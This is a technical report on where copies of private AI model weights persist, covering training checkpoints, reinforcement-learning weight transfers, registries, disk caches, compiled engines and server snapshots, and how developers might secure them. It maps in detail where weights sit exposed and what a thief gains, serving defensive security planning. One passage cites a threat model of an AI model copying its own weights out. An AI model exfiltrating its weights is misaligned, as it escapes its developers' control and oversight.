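# Where copies of AI model weights persist, and how to secure them

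## What are model weights, and what counts as a copy?

A trained AI model is a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters. A computer that has these numbers and the instructions for combining them can run the model. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep the weights of their strongest models private and sell access over the internet. Customers send text and get text back, and the weights never leave the company's systems. Other developers publish their weights for anyone to download. Weight security concerns where the weights of private models are stored, who could take them, and how much of the model a thief would then have.

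### Why the weights are enough

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. The lists pass through a stack of layers. Each layer multiplies them by grids of weights, called matrices, and applies a few fixed operations. After the last layer, the model outputs a probability for every token that could come next. The system picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. A single matrix that turns 10,000 numbers into 10,000 others has 100 million weights, and a large model has many such matrices. Training starts from random weights and adjusts them in small steps until the predictions are good. The operations are the same before and after training, so everything the model has learned is in the weights.

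A model's architecture specifies how the weights are combined, including the number of layers, the size of each matrix and the order of operations. The American research organisation RAND argued in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) that a thief who has the weights needs only two more things to use the model: computing power and the architecture. RAND put the cost of computing power at less than half a cent per thousand tokens. The architecture is a weak barrier because many employees need to know it, an engineer can memorise it, and an outsider might infer it from the structure of the weights. Reproducing the weights from scratch is far harder because it takes the training data, the algorithmic work and the computing budget. RAND cited training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both models from 2023.

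Whoever holds the weights also avoids most of the developer's safeguards. Filters on questions and answers, usage logs, rate limits and account bans depend on separate software on the developer's servers, which is not part of the weights. The model's tendency to refuse certain requests, such as for help building a weapon, is stored in the weights, but the holder can remove it with further training.

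Lawful uses of published models illustrate what someone with a copy of the weights can do. Smalley (2026), in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House*, reported that Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere used Chinese open-weight models for customer assistance, coding and inventory. According to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*, Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, built its flagship proprietary model on a base model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Anysphere thus ran, altered and resold the model in one product. A thief would lack the licence and might struggle to sell openly, but the technical steps are the same. The original developer could not easily observe this use either. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), which investigated these companies together with the House's China committee, found much of the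 American use of such models hard to track, even though nobody had to hide it.

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) compares a stolen weight file with stolen know-how, such as a better training method. The file gives "immediate, deployable capability" with no further research, whereas know-how is useful only to someone with the data, chips and engineers to apply it. But the file is limited to one model, which its developer will in time replace, while know-how carries over to every later model. The two overlap somewhat, since the weights can reveal some of the methods that produced them.

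Few losses of model weights are publicly known. RAND counted one case, "and arguably two", in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly, and pointed to Meta's language model in March 2023 and a model from the French company Mistral in January 2024. Alper wrote for Reuters, in *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*, that few cases of stolen weights are known. She was reporting on letters in which Congressman Ro Khanna asked five American companies for data on every known attempt. The small number of known cases is weak evidence that few have occurred, because national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the attacks by well-resourced states that they knew of had never become public.

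RAND noted that guarding particular copies of a model has no further value once the developer has published it. The rest of this report therefore covers only weights that someone still intends to keep private.

### How large a copy is

The size of a set of weights follows from two numbers:

size in bytes = number of parameters × bytes per parameter

The weights of a model with one trillion parameters fill 2 terabytes (TB) when each parameter is stored in 16 bits, or two bytes. They fill 1 TB at 8 bits and 0.5 TB at 4 bits. Storing weights with fewer bits is called quantization, and it makes the model somewhat less accurate.

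Real file sizes differ a little from the formula. For example, many 4-bit formats also store a scaling factor for each small group of weights. One 8-bit factor for every 32 weights adds a quarter of a bit per weight, which brings the trillion-parameter model to about 0.53 TB. Some models, known as mixtures of experts, use only part of their weights for any one token, but all the weights must still be stored, so the formula uses the total count.

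RAND treated the size of model weights as an advantage for the defender, because terabytes being copied out are easier to notice than a document. The advantage is real compared with know-how. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that a person can pass on some know-how in a short conversation. Size protects less against someone who can reach the hardware, because 2 TB fits on a single ordinary drive. Quantizing the weights to 4 bits also cuts the amount of data a thief has to move by three quarters.

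### Where the numbers sit

Weights usually start out in an object store, a networked storage service for large files. To run the model, a server fetches them, often to its own local disk, then loads them through host memory, its ordinary working memory, into the high-bandwidth memory (HBM) of its accelerators, the chips that do the model's arithmetic. Some systems skip one of these steps. Each move matters for security because it creates a new copy without removing the old one. The files remain in the object store after the server fetches them, and on the local disk after the accelerators load them, until a person or program deletes them.

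Security engineers sort data into three states. Weights on a disk are at rest, weights crossing a network or a cable between chips are in transit, and weights that a processor is calculating with are in use. Encryption protects weights at rest and in transit well, provided the keys are safe. Weights in use are harder to protect, because ordinary arithmetic needs the unencrypted numbers. The draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) calls for physical tamper protection around the compute cores and accelerator memory, where data is unencrypted during computation. A white paper by Anthropic describes another approach, confidential computing, in which the hardware isolates a running model from the machine's operator.

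Temporary storage is easy to overlook in this scheme. A cached file on a server's disk is at rest, like the master file in the object store, though it isn't meant for long-term storage. The European Union's code of practice for providers of general-purpose AI lists temporary storage separately. ASIS International reported that providers must prevent unauthorised access to unreleased models' parameters during transport, at rest and in temporary storage.

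Copies sit in the same chain of places wherever people work with the model. RAND listed five settings that need protection: training, research on trained models, the developer's internal use, the public service, and installations that other organisations run on their own premises. Some copies are outside data centres. In the talk *Security*, published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker said weights are sometimes still on researchers' own hardware and laptops, and expected companies to scale this back.

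### One copy, many machines

A large model does not fit on one accelerator. If each had 200 gigabytes of HBM, a round figure, the trillion-parameter model would need at least ten accelerators at 16 bits, five at 8 bits and three at 4 bits, not counting memory for users' requests.

Engineers divide the model in two main ways, and often combine them. They can give each accelerator a set of consecutive layers, so that with 80 layers and ten accelerators, the first holds layers 1 to 8. Or they can cut every matrix into strips and give each accelerator one strip of each. Either way, the ten accelerators together hold one copy of the model, and none can answer a question using only its tenth.

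Developers also split large models into many files for storage, and object stores commonly spread files over many drives, so a drive pulled from a rack may well hold only a piece of a model. A server's local disk, however, can have room for the whole model.

Splitting the weights across accelerators protects them less than one might expect from the size of each slice. If a company runs twenty copies of the model, called replicas, and splits each one the same way across ten accelerators, every slice exists in twenty places. A thief could in principle take each of the ten slices from a different replica, but the slices must come from the same version of the model, and the thief has to work out how they fit together.

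### Four classes of what can leak

Some things derived from a model's weights are worth more to a thief than others. The table sorts them into four classes by what the holder can do with them.

| Class | What it is | Example | What an attacker gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copy | All the weights, at their original values | The full set of model files in an object store | The whole model, to run, retrain, compress or resell |
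| Working derivative | Different numbers, computed from the weights, that still run as a model | A 4-bit version of a 16-bit model | Most of the model's usefulness, often in a smaller file |
| Fragment | Part of a copy | The slice in one accelerator's HBM | Nothing that runs; hints about the architecture; a share of the whole |
| Trace | Data that reveals something about the weights but cannot run | A record of how long the model takes to answer | Clues to the model's size or design |

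An exact copy can be split across devices, so the ten accelerators above together hold one exact copy. Encryption doesn't change a copy's class, because the encrypted file still contains the same weights. A thief without the key can't use them yet but may get the key later.

Working derivatives range from compressed versions, which stay close to the original, to distilled models, which are new models that developers train to imitate it. An adapter, a small set of added weights that changes a model's behaviour, is also a derivative, but it runs only with its base model. Someone who steals only an adapter can run the whole product if the base model is published, but cannot use the adapter if the base is private.

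How much an attacker gains from a fragment depends on what else they have. An attacker with nine of ten slices doesn't have a working model, but needs only the last slice to have an exact copy.

Traces are the least certain class. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that outsiders might infer part of a new model's architecture from its outputs and its latency, the delay before it answers. That falls far short of the weights, but a large enough collection of answers can be used to train an imitation. For this reason, Thiergart and colleagues list a model's outputs among the assets to protect. Most of the experts RAND consulted in 2024 agreed that the feasibility of attacks specific to AI, including extraction and distillation, was highly uncertain.

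### RAND's scale of attackers and defences

How much protection a copy needs depends on who might try to steal it. RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, listed 38 attack methods, and defined five classes of attacker by "operational capacity" (OC), each with a matching security level (SL). In the full definitions, which Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reprint, each class covers operations roughly comparable to the following, or less capable.

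| Attacker class | People and time | Budget | Starting position | Level meant to stop it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateurs | One person with limited expertise, several days | Up to $1,000 | No infrastructure, no access | SL1 |
| OC2: professional opportunists | One capable professional, several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal attack tools, no access | SL2 |
| OC3: crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months | Up to $1 million | Major attack infrastructure; an insider has fewer means but real access | SL3 |
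| OC4: standard operations by leading state-level institutions | 100 people, a year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure and state resources | SL4 |
| OC5: top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people with skills years ahead of public knowledge, several years | Up to $1 billion | Infrastructure and access built up over decades | SL5 |

The levels are cumulative, and the higher ones are worded more tentatively. A system at SL1 "can likely thwart" amateurs, while one at SL5 "could plausibly be claimed to thwart" most top-priority operations by the most capable states. A level describes the protection of a model as a whole, because a single less secure copy defeats strong protection elsewhere.

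RAND grouped disgruntled researchers and criminal gangs together in OC3 because defending against either costs about the same, though they have little else in common. SL2 therefore does not cover insiders, even though RAND called them one of the biggest risks for a system at that level. Thiergart and colleagues add another kind of insider, an AI model that tries to copy its own weights out. They expect defences against states to cover much of this threat, and their first draft has no measures specific to it.

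In 2024, RAND judged SL5 impossible to achieve with the means then available. The task force behind the SL5 draft wants AI companies to have the option of reaching it by 2028 or 2029. RAND's experts largely agreed on what SL1 and SL2 require, but they disagreed about what SL4 and SL5 should require. Some thought SL3's measures would already stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation.

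## Which copies does training leave behind?

Training leaves behind earlier and parallel versions of a model, which a developer overlooks if it guards only the finished one. A large training run usually has two stages. In pretraining, the model learns over weeks or months to predict text from an enormous collection of documents. In post-training, the developer turns it into a usable product, increasingly through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training reinforces whatever scored well. Both stages save weights in many places, mostly because interruptions are expensive.

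### Why runs save checkpoints

Thousands of accelerators work on one model in step, so a single failed process can halt them all. *Leto* (Kim, Kim and Kim, 2026) cites a projection that a job on 131,072 GPUs would fail about every 14 minutes. Without a saved state, each failure would restart the run from random weights. Training systems therefore save a checkpoint at intervals. After a failure, they load the latest one and repeat the work done since it was saved.

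Developers also return to earlier checkpoints for reasons other than hardware failure. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the Chinese company DeepSeek's account of its 1.6-trillion-parameter model, mentions rollbacks after loss spikes, which are sudden jumps in the model's prediction error. Google wrote in *Gemini* (2023), its report on the first Gemini models, that it expected silent data corruption to affect training every week or two. In silent data corruption, a chip returns wrong numbers without reporting an error. An engineer who notices such a fault late needs a checkpoint from before it began, so keeping only the newest one is risky.

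### What a checkpoint contains

Resuming training takes more than the weights. At each step, training computes a number for each weight, called a gradient, that indicates which way and how strongly to change it. The widely used Adam algorithm keeps two running averages for each weight, one of its gradients and one of their squares, and uses them to set the direction and size of the next change. In the common mixed-precision setup, accelerators compute with 16-bit weights. A single change is often too small to register in 16 bits, so the system also keeps a 32-bit master copy of the weights, where small changes can add up.

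| Part of the checkpoint | Bytes per parameter | One trillion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit weights | 2 | 2 TB |
| 32-bit master copy | 4 | 4 TB |
| Running average of gradients | 4 | 4 TB |
| Running average of squared gradients | 4 | 4 TB |
| Total | 14 | 14 TB |

A checkpoint also records small items such as the step number and the position in the training data. Checkpoint sizes vary with the training setup. The training software that RadixArk describes in *Miles v0.1* (2026) can store the two averages in 16 bits, which reduces the total to 10 bytes per parameter. DeepSeek trained most of its parameters with a different algorithm, Muon, which needs only one running average.

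A thief who wants to run the model needs only the 2 TB of 16-bit weights, one seventh of the checkpoint. The master copy would also work, because rounding it to 16 bits gives the same weights. The running averages are useful only for continuing the run exactly where it stopped, and a thief without them could resume training with new averages, which would take some extra training time.

Engineers usually count the master copy as part of the optimizer state, so files labelled as optimizer state can contain the whole model. *Miles v0.1* has an option to keep the optimizer state on disk and load it into HBM piece by piece. RadixArk needed this option for a run on a model with 744 billion parameters. The master copy always stays at 32 bits, so those files held about 3 TB of usable weights. A search for files labelled as model weights would miss them.

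Companies with private models rarely publish how many old checkpoints they keep or for how long. Deleting them saves little money. At an assumed price of $20 per terabyte per month, a 14 TB checkpoint costs $280 a month to store, which is trivial beside a training budget of tens of millions of dollars. A checkpoint from the first weeks of pretraining is a weak model, so it is worth less to a thief than one from the end of pretraining, which has nearly all the knowledge of the finished product and little or none of its training to refuse dangerous requests.

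### From the accelerators to storage

During training, each accelerator holds a shard, its own part of the weights and optimizer state. At a checkpoint, the accelerators write their shards in parallel to a directory of many files. Developers also train on several batches of data at once by giving each batch to a different group of accelerators. If every group holds the full weights, eight groups hold eight copies in HBM. Many developers save memory by splitting the optimizer state, and sometimes the weights, across the groups.

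A thief often doesn't have to work out how a checkpoint's slices fit together. According to *Miles v0.1*, engineers can load a checkpoint from Megatron-LM, Nvidia's widely used training software, onto a different arrangement of accelerators from the one that saved it. The files therefore contain the information needed to reassemble the model.

Writing 14 TB to shared storage is slow, and the accelerators would sit idle during the write. *MegaScale* (2024) describes a two-step method for training on more than 10,000 GPUs. Each accelerator first copies its state into host memory, which takes several seconds, and then resumes training. A background process then moves the data to a distributed file system. During this transfer, the same checkpoint exists in the host memory of the training machines and, in part, on the file system.

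According to the survey *Efficient Training of Large Language Models on Distributed Infrastructures* (2024), GEMINI, a 2023 system unrelated to Google's models of that name, keeps checkpoints in host memory and chooses which machines hold them so that a failure is unlikely to destroy every copy. A replacement machine can then fetch the state from a neighbour much faster than from remote storage. The speed also makes frequent saving practical. In the comparison in *FFTrainer* (2025), GEMINI saved a checkpoint every minute, and the newer FFTrainer saved one at every training step.

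Frontier developers do something similar. While training its Gemini models, Google kept redundant copies of the model state in memory and used an intact copy to recover from hardware failures. It reported that its largest training job spent 97% of its time on useful work, up from 85% for earlier models. Developers are unlikely to give up such copies for security reasons when they bring a gain of that size on a run costing tens or hundreds of millions of dollars.

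Copies in memory disappear when the power goes off, so the survey recommends keeping stored checkpoints as well. In-memory checkpointing therefore adds to the stored copies rather than replacing them. The memory copies can also end up in storage. *TierCheck* (2026) reports that GEMINI writes its buffers to the shared file system when a failure occurs.

### Leto: training state that outlives the process

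An in-memory checkpoint is a snapshot of an earlier moment, but Leto, a research system that Kim and colleagues presented in October 2026, preserves the working state itself. Normally the training process owns the memory that holds the model, so the operating system reclaims that memory when the process dies. In Leto, a separate program on the same machine called the state manager owns this memory, and the training process only attaches to it. If the training process crashes but the hardware still works, a standby process that has already done most of its start-up attaches to the same memory and continues training.

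The crash may have damaged some of the memory or interrupted an update halfway. Leto can rebuild lost parts of the model from parity data that it stores in host memory. The parity data takes up 34 megabytes for every 2 gigabytes of model state, which is far too small to yield the model alone. To handle interrupted updates, Leto changes the weights in small chunks and keeps the old values of each chunk until that chunk is fully updated.

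Kim and colleagues tested Leto on clusters of 6 and 72 GPUs with models of 4 to 49 billion parameters, killing one training process every ten minutes. Leto recovered in 6 to 19 seconds, between 3.6 and 6.5 times faster than the best competing system on each model. With each system at its best checkpoint interval, Leto spent 94.2% of the time on productive training on the largest model, compared with 80.5% for an improved version of GEMINI.

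The gain depends on how many failures leave the hardware usable. Leto was 0.8 percentage points worse than the improved GEMINI when every failure in the test destroyed or disabled a machine, and 3.5 points better when a third of the failures were recoverable. Evidence on the real share of recoverable failures is mixed, with Kim and colleagues citing 22.7% across 19 large jobs at ByteDance and 73% in a study of a 256-GPU cluster. Results for clusters as large as those used in frontier runs come only from simulation.

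The main security consequence is that the weights stay in accelerator memory after the training process stops, for as long as the state manager runs. A developer who uses such a system would have to shut down the state manager too before handing a machine to another team. Leto's ordinary checkpoints, which it still needs to recover from hardware failures, would remain in storage.

### Reinforcement learning sends the weights out again and again

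Reinforcement learning needs many attempts at each task, and running the model to generate them takes more time than updating the weights. Developers therefore often use one set of machines to generate attempts and another, the trainers, to update the weights. After each update, or every few updates, the new weights have to reach every machine that generates attempts. *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a fleet in which every replica has the full weights and receives each new version directly from the trainers.

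Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *NeMo-DCR* that moving all the weights of a one-trillion-parameter model between two Amazon cloud regions took 87.5 minutes. They also found that only about 1% to 2% of the 16-bit values change in a training step. The rest stay the same because of rounding, which is also why a master copy is necessary. Near 0.01, neighbouring values in the usual 16-bit format are about 0.00006 apart. A typical step in their experiments moved a weight by about 0.000001, so only about one weight in sixty would round to a new value.

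Several systems now send only the changes to the weights. To find these changes, Jiang and colleagues keep the previous version of the weights in the trainers' host memory, which adds another full copy. The sender in *Miles v0.1* keeps a similar snapshot. Each sample-generating machine stores a complete checkpoint on its own disk, applies the changes to it and reloads the model, so it has the weights both on disk and in HBM.

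Cursor used this approach in production. Its *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes training a coding model with 1.04 trillion parameters, built on the Moonshot AI base model mentioned earlier. At every training step, the trainers uploaded the weight changes to shared storage on Amazon's cloud, compressed to "a handful of gigabytes". An outside company, Fireworks AI, ran the clusters that generated samples, which were in the United States and Europe. Each cluster downloaded the changes and rebuilt the weights, with no direct connection to the training cluster.

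In such an arrangement, current weights exist at another company and on two continents before the model has any users. The files of changes also weaken the protection that the weights' size provides. Each file is useless without the version it applies to, but someone who had once obtained the full 2 TB could keep that copy current with a few gigabytes per step.

Other designs put the weights in an intermediate store so the trainers don't have to wait for each receiver. *RollArt* (2025) writes them to a store in the memory of other machines after every step, and *Laminar* (2025) keeps them in the host memory of the machines that generate samples. These stores hold the weights unpacked and ready to load.

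Sample generation can also run on whatever hardware is idle, which takes the weights further from the training cluster. *TensorHub* (2026) tests using spare machines in a second data centre. *ROSE* (2026) pushes the weights onto GPUs that are also serving other models to users at the same time. *RLBoost* (2025) uses preemptible machines, which are cheap rented computers that the cloud provider can take back at short notice. A developer who loses a machine this way may have no chance to erase the weights first, and must then rely on the provider to erase them.

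Some engineering work reduces the exposure as a side effect. *WeightBridge* (Jiang, Hsia and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPUs in one production system were stalled on weight transfers for up to 27% of the time. Many frameworks send a full copy to every receiving process because they don't identify which parts each one needs. The WeightBridge system sends each process only the parts it needs, though the number of replicas stays the same.

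### Copies for testing and research

Developers test a model repeatedly while it trains. The machines that generate samples can run the tests on the weights they already have, but this interrupts sample generation. *Miles v0.1* also allows testing on separate machines, which receive a snapshot of the weights, or through any outside service that can read a checkpoint directory. Cursor moved GPUs to a temporary test installation for each version it wanted to examine and copied the weights there from another region. If nobody deletes the snapshots after testing, the test system accumulates copies of the model from throughout the run.

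Researchers also fork runs by starting from an existing checkpoint, changing the data or settings, and training a separate version with its own checkpoints. Forks can be part of the production process too. DeepSeek trained specialist models for different domains, and separate ones for different amounts of reasoning, then used distillation to combine their abilities in the final model. Each specialist is a full-sized model, and its weights must remain available while the final model learns from it.

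Many developers also keep a running average of the weights during training or average several late checkpoints, because the result often performs better than any single checkpoint. Averaged weights count as a working derivative in the earlier table, but the developer may choose them as the model to release. The averaged file is then the most valuable one from the run, even though it looks like a by-product.

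Interpretability researchers study how a model produces its answers by recording and altering the numbers passed between its layers, which usually means loading the weights into research software. To see how an ability emerges, they may load a series of checkpoints. Remote tools can let them do this while the weights stay on a protected server, but a team without such tools needs its own copies.

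Crashes can create unplanned copies of weights. When a program fails, the operating system can save its memory to a file, known as a crash dump or core dump, to help engineers find the fault. Some accelerator tools can also include high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in the dump. A dump from a training machine may therefore contain that machine's shard of the weights, as well as neighbouring machines' checkpoints if its host memory held them. One dump usually holds only part of the weights. The bigger danger is that engineers attach dumps to fault reports and may send them to hardware or software suppliers. Programs that serve the model to users create similar snapshots.

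Researchers' own machines are the hardest place to check for copies. In May 2025, the speaker in *Security* described keeping weights on laptops as an existing practice, but companies may have tightened their rules since. Smaller experimental models fit easily on a laptop, and many laptops have enough storage for a trillion-parameter model at 4 bits, though they could not run it at a useful speed.

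### A hypothetical count for one run

The table shows how many copies of an imaginary one-trillion-parameter model exist on one day during reinforcement learning. All the quantities are assumptions, chosen to be plausible for a developer that uses the methods above. Each checkpoint counts as one copy, although it contains the weights at two precisions. The count excludes the duplicates that storage systems make to guard against disk failure.

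| Where the copies are | Copies | Data |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining checkpoints in the object store | 10 | 140 TB |
| Recent reinforcement learning checkpoints | 5 | 70 TB |
| Trainers' HBM: four groups, one shared optimizer state | 4 | 20 TB |
| In-memory checkpoint on neighbouring machines | 1 | 14 TB |
| Previous version in host memory, for finding changes | 1 | 2 TB |
| Starting version in shared storage, for applying changes | 1 | 2 TB |
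| HBM of 20 sample-generating replicas | 20 | 40 TB |
| Local disks of the same replicas | 20 | 40 TB |
| Final weights of six specialist models | 6 | 12 TB |
| Test snapshots | 5 | 10 TB |
| Interpretability copies | 3 | 6 TB |
| Averaged weights | 1 | 2 TB |
| Total | 77 | 358 TB |

Of the 77 copies, 51 are on disks or in object storage and would survive a power cut. The total excludes copies in crash dumps and on laptops, and the developer may not know how many of those exist. The storage bill is a poor guide to where the copies are. Deleting eight of the ten pretraining checkpoints would free 112 TB but remove only eight copies. Adding 20 more replicas would take 80 TB and create 40 copies.

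## Which copies does running a model for users create?

A developer releasing a model copies the finished weights to every machine that will answer users' requests. The number of copies grows with demand, and a popular model may need hundreds of replicas on several continents. Fetching a terabyte from another region takes a long time, so the software that delivers weights stores copies at many points along the way. Frontier developers publish little about how they deliver private weights, but open-source tools for the same job are documented in detail. In-house systems face the same delays, so they probably leave copies in similar places to the open-source tools.

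### From the object store to the registry

A release begins with the chosen checkpoint in an object store. Qi, Zhang and Zhou (2026) report in *Cloud-Native AI Model Management and Distribution for Inference Workloads* that engineers often then download the weights with improvised scripts, copy them by hand between storage areas, or share them through unsecured file systems. There may be no full list of the resulting copies.

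Qi and colleagues, who maintain several open-source delivery tools, propose packaging model weights like other software. Companies already pack each program, with the files it needs, into a container image and upload it to a registry, a server that stores such packages and sends them to other machines. A model package, which is uploaded the same way, contains the weight files and a manifest, a short list of each file's type, size and digest. The digest is a fingerprint computed from the file's contents, so identical files have identical digests. In their example, the package holds the weight files in raw form, so anyone who can read the registry's unencrypted storage can load them directly.

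Harbor, a widely used open-source registry, gives a developer more control than scripts do. It can restrict who uploads and downloads, and it logs every upload, download and deletion. It can also create more copies, by automatically replicating packages from a central registry to registries closer to users, or to a standby in case the main one fails. Each of these registries holds a full copy of every version replicated to it.

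Harbor's retention rules can delete old versions automatically, but according to Harbor's *Garbage Collection*, deleting a package does not free its storage. The files remain until garbage collection, a separate clean-up job, removes those that no manifest refers to any more. An administrator can schedule the job hourly, daily, weekly or not at all, and it always skips files uploaded in the previous two hours. If two packages share a weight file, for example because only a settings file changed between them, the job can remove the weights only after both packages are deleted. Quay, a registry from Red Hat, lets users restore deleted packages for 14 days by default. This protects against mistakes, but it also lets anyone with the right access retrieve a deleted model during that time.

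### From machine to machine

If 500 servers each download a 1 TB model from one registry, the registry has to send 500 TB, which would take about 11 hours over an assumed connection of 100 gigabits per second. Dragonfly, a tool that works with Harbor, avoids this bottleneck with peer-to-peer distribution. It cuts the weight files into pieces and sends different pieces to different servers, which then pass them on to each other. Qi and colleagues report that this uses 70% to 80% of each server's bandwidth. If every server also had a 100-gigabit connection, each could in the ideal case receive the whole model in about two minutes.

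Sharing weights between servers is faster but less secure, because every server that holds the weights also sends them to others. The registry's log records only the transfers the registry handles, so it misses those between servers. Dragonfly's *Dfdaemon*, the settings reference for the program on each server, lists sharing with other servers as on by default. It leaves blank the certificates that servers would use to verify each other's identity, so an operator has to add them.

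Each server also keeps what it downloads. By default, Dragonfly stores the pieces on the local disk and keeps them when it restarts. It deletes a file 30 days after it was last accessed. It also starts deleting files when the disk is more than 90% full and stops when usage falls to 70%.

Some servers receive a model's weights before they run it. Harbor can trigger Dragonfly to copy a model to chosen servers ahead of an expected rise in demand, so that new replicas can load it from the local disk. If demand doesn't rise, those servers hold a full copy of a model they have never run.

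### On the server's disk

Many companies use Kubernetes, an open-source system that starts and stops programs across a group of servers, and it can now deliver model packages itself. Kubernetes' *KEP-4639* (2024), the design document for this feature, lists serving language models among its intended uses. When a replica is due to start, the Kubernetes agent on the server calls the container runtime, the software that downloads and runs packages, to fetch the model. The runtime stores the files on the local disk and gives the serving program access to them through a read-only directory. Kubernetes' *Use an Image Volume With a Pod* lists the feature as stable and on by default in version 1.36. Read-only access prevents the serving program from altering the weights, but an intruder who controls that program can still copy them.

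The files stay on the disk when the replica stops, so that the next one can start quickly. According to Kubernetes' *Garbage Collection*, the agent looks for unused packages every five minutes but deletes them only once disk use passes a threshold, starting with the one unused for longest. OKD, a version of Kubernetes, starts deleting at 85% by default and stops at 80%. A server with 30 TB of otherwise empty disk space could therefore accumulate 25 versions of a 1 TB model before the agent deleted any.

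Originally, only disk use triggered deletion. Kubernetes' *KEP-4210* added an optional age limit, after which the agent deletes an unused package regardless of how much disk space is free. However, the agent loses its record of each package's age when it restarts. If the limit were 30 days and the agent restarted every two weeks for updates, no package would ever reach the limit.

A server that uses both Dragonfly and a container runtime can hold two copies of the weights on the same disk, one in Dragonfly's cache and one in the runtime's storage. Each tool has its own clean-up rules, so deleting one copy leaves the other in place.

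Developers can also load weights without saving them to a server's local disk. Amazon's guide *Accelerate model loading on Amazon EKS* describes software that streams weights from the object store into accelerator memory. With the right setting, each accelerator's process fetches only its own slice. Streaming removes one long-lived copy per server, but every restart then depends on the network. AWS warns that servers starting at the same moment can compete for a shared connection and slow each other down. A developer with fast storage near its accelerators can probably gain this security with little loss of performance.

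### In host memory and HBM

When a program reads a file, the operating system usually keeps the contents in spare host memory in case something reads the file again. This file cache can hold an entire model if the server has enough memory. The serving program doesn't request or control this copy, which can remain after the program exits. The copy disappears when the operating system needs the space, someone deletes the file, or the machine restarts. *Fast Recovery for LLM Serving via Decoupled Device Memory Lifetime in Dynamo* (Saereesitthipitak, Feigin and colleagues, 2026) treats weights in the file cache as the normal condition for a fast restart. The paper describes Dynamo, Nvidia's open-source software for serving models.

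Some serving programs deliberately put weights in host memory. vLLM, a popular open-source example, has a feature that frees the accelerators for other work without shutting the server down. vLLM's *Sleep Mode* describes two main levels. Level 1 moves the weights to host memory, and the program can quickly move them back. A server at this level looks idle but still holds the whole model, and the documentation gives no time limit after which the program would drop it. Level 2 discards the weights, which suits a developer who wants fewer copies, though the program still needs a copy stored elsewhere to reload them when it wakes.

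The last copy is in HBM, where the accelerators read the weights for every token. *CLOAKLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) points out that this copy stays unchanged for as long as the service runs, often on a cloud company's machines. Training replaces the weights in HBM at every step, whereas a serving replica may hold the same weights for weeks. An attacker who could read that memory could therefore copy the model slowly, one part at a time, without mixing versions.

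### Compiled files, with and without weights

Before a model can run fast, software has to translate its operations into machine code for one type of chip. This compilation can take minutes, so serving programs save the result. Only some compilers include the weights in the saved files.

vLLM by default uses torch.compile, the compiler in the PyTorch machine-learning library. It compiles the operations but leaves out the weights. The saved files hold small programs for the accelerator, called kernels, and a description of the order in which they run. According to AWS, these files take up about 15 megabytes for a 60-gigabyte model, which is far too small to contain it. In the four classes of leak, they are traces.

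These traces spread widely because they save time and seem harmless. In AWS's tests, a saved cache cut the compilation step for a 60-gigabyte model from about 53 seconds to 6. AWS suggests uploading the files to an object store and copying them to every new server. vLLM's documentation recommends copying the whole cache directory to other installations. AWS Neuron's *Compilation Cache*, which covers Amazon's own AI chips, describes an optional store that sits on a shared network drive and survives restarts. All of these tools work without keeping the files secret, so a developer who considers its architecture sensitive has to protect them itself.

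By default, Nvidia's TensorRT compiler writes a model's weights and kernels into a compiled file called an engine, often quantizing the weights first. A large model typically has one engine file per accelerator. The complete set of files is a working derivative of the model, or an exact copy if the compiler keeps the original values. Engineers can also build engines without weights and add the weights later.

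Engines usually work only on the type of chip they were built for, so a developer that serves a model on three types of GPU may keep three sets of engines, each containing the whole model. A search for weight files can easily miss them because their names and format are different. They can still be recognized by their size, since a file containing only kernels is never close to a terabyte. The problem may be shrinking, because AWS describes TensorRT-LLM, Nvidia's version of TensorRT for language models, as moving to a newer method that supports torch.compile alongside its "legacy engine build".

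### Snapshots of a ready server

Even with the weights nearby and the kernels compiled, a serving program needs time to connect its accelerators and prepare them for work. Dynamo can save a program that has already finished this preparation and later restore it. Saereesitthipitak and colleagues describe the process in four steps:

1. The serving program loads the model and completes its preparation, but accepts no requests from users.
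2. It releases memory that it can easily recreate. Most of this is space for the KV cache, the intermediate results that a model keeps for each conversation, which is still empty.
3. The snapshot software freezes the program's work on the accelerators and copies the remaining contents of their memory into host memory.
4. It writes the program's own memory, together with the data from the accelerators, to durable storage.

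To recover from a crash, the software reverses these steps, on the same server or on another with compatible hardware.

The weights are typically the largest item left after step 2. A basic snapshot therefore contains the whole model, in files that look like a record of a program's memory. During step 3, the server briefly holds the weights in both HBM and host memory. In Nvidia's tests, the snapshots went to a network file system, where they could outlast the server that produced them.

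A snapshot records everything in the program's memory, so besides the weights it may contain the passwords or keys that the program used to fetch the model. It doesn't contain users' conversations, because the software takes the snapshot before any arrive. The agent that takes the snapshot needs privileged access to the serving program, so an attacker who gained control of that agent could copy the model from memory without touching the stored files.

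vLLM's documentation describes an experimental snapshot with a smaller footprint. It saves the accelerator state in host memory and writes nothing to durable storage, so the saved state is lost when the serving program shuts down. It can wake a sleeping server but cannot recover one that has crashed.

### Dynamo's memory service

Dynamo can keep the weights out of snapshots by separating them from the serving program. As in Leto, the training system described earlier, a separate program owns the memory that holds the weights. Dynamo runs one such program, the GPU Memory Service, for each accelerator. The first serving program to start loads the weights and marks them as final, after which serving programs can read but not change them. If a serving program crashes, the weights stay in HBM, and its replacement connects to them without loading them again.

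Before a snapshot, the serving program disconnects from the memory service. It keeps the memory addresses of the weights, but the snapshot doesn't contain the weights themselves. After a restore, the program reconnects to the weights at the same addresses. If the accelerator has failed, the memory service on the new one must first load the weights from storage.

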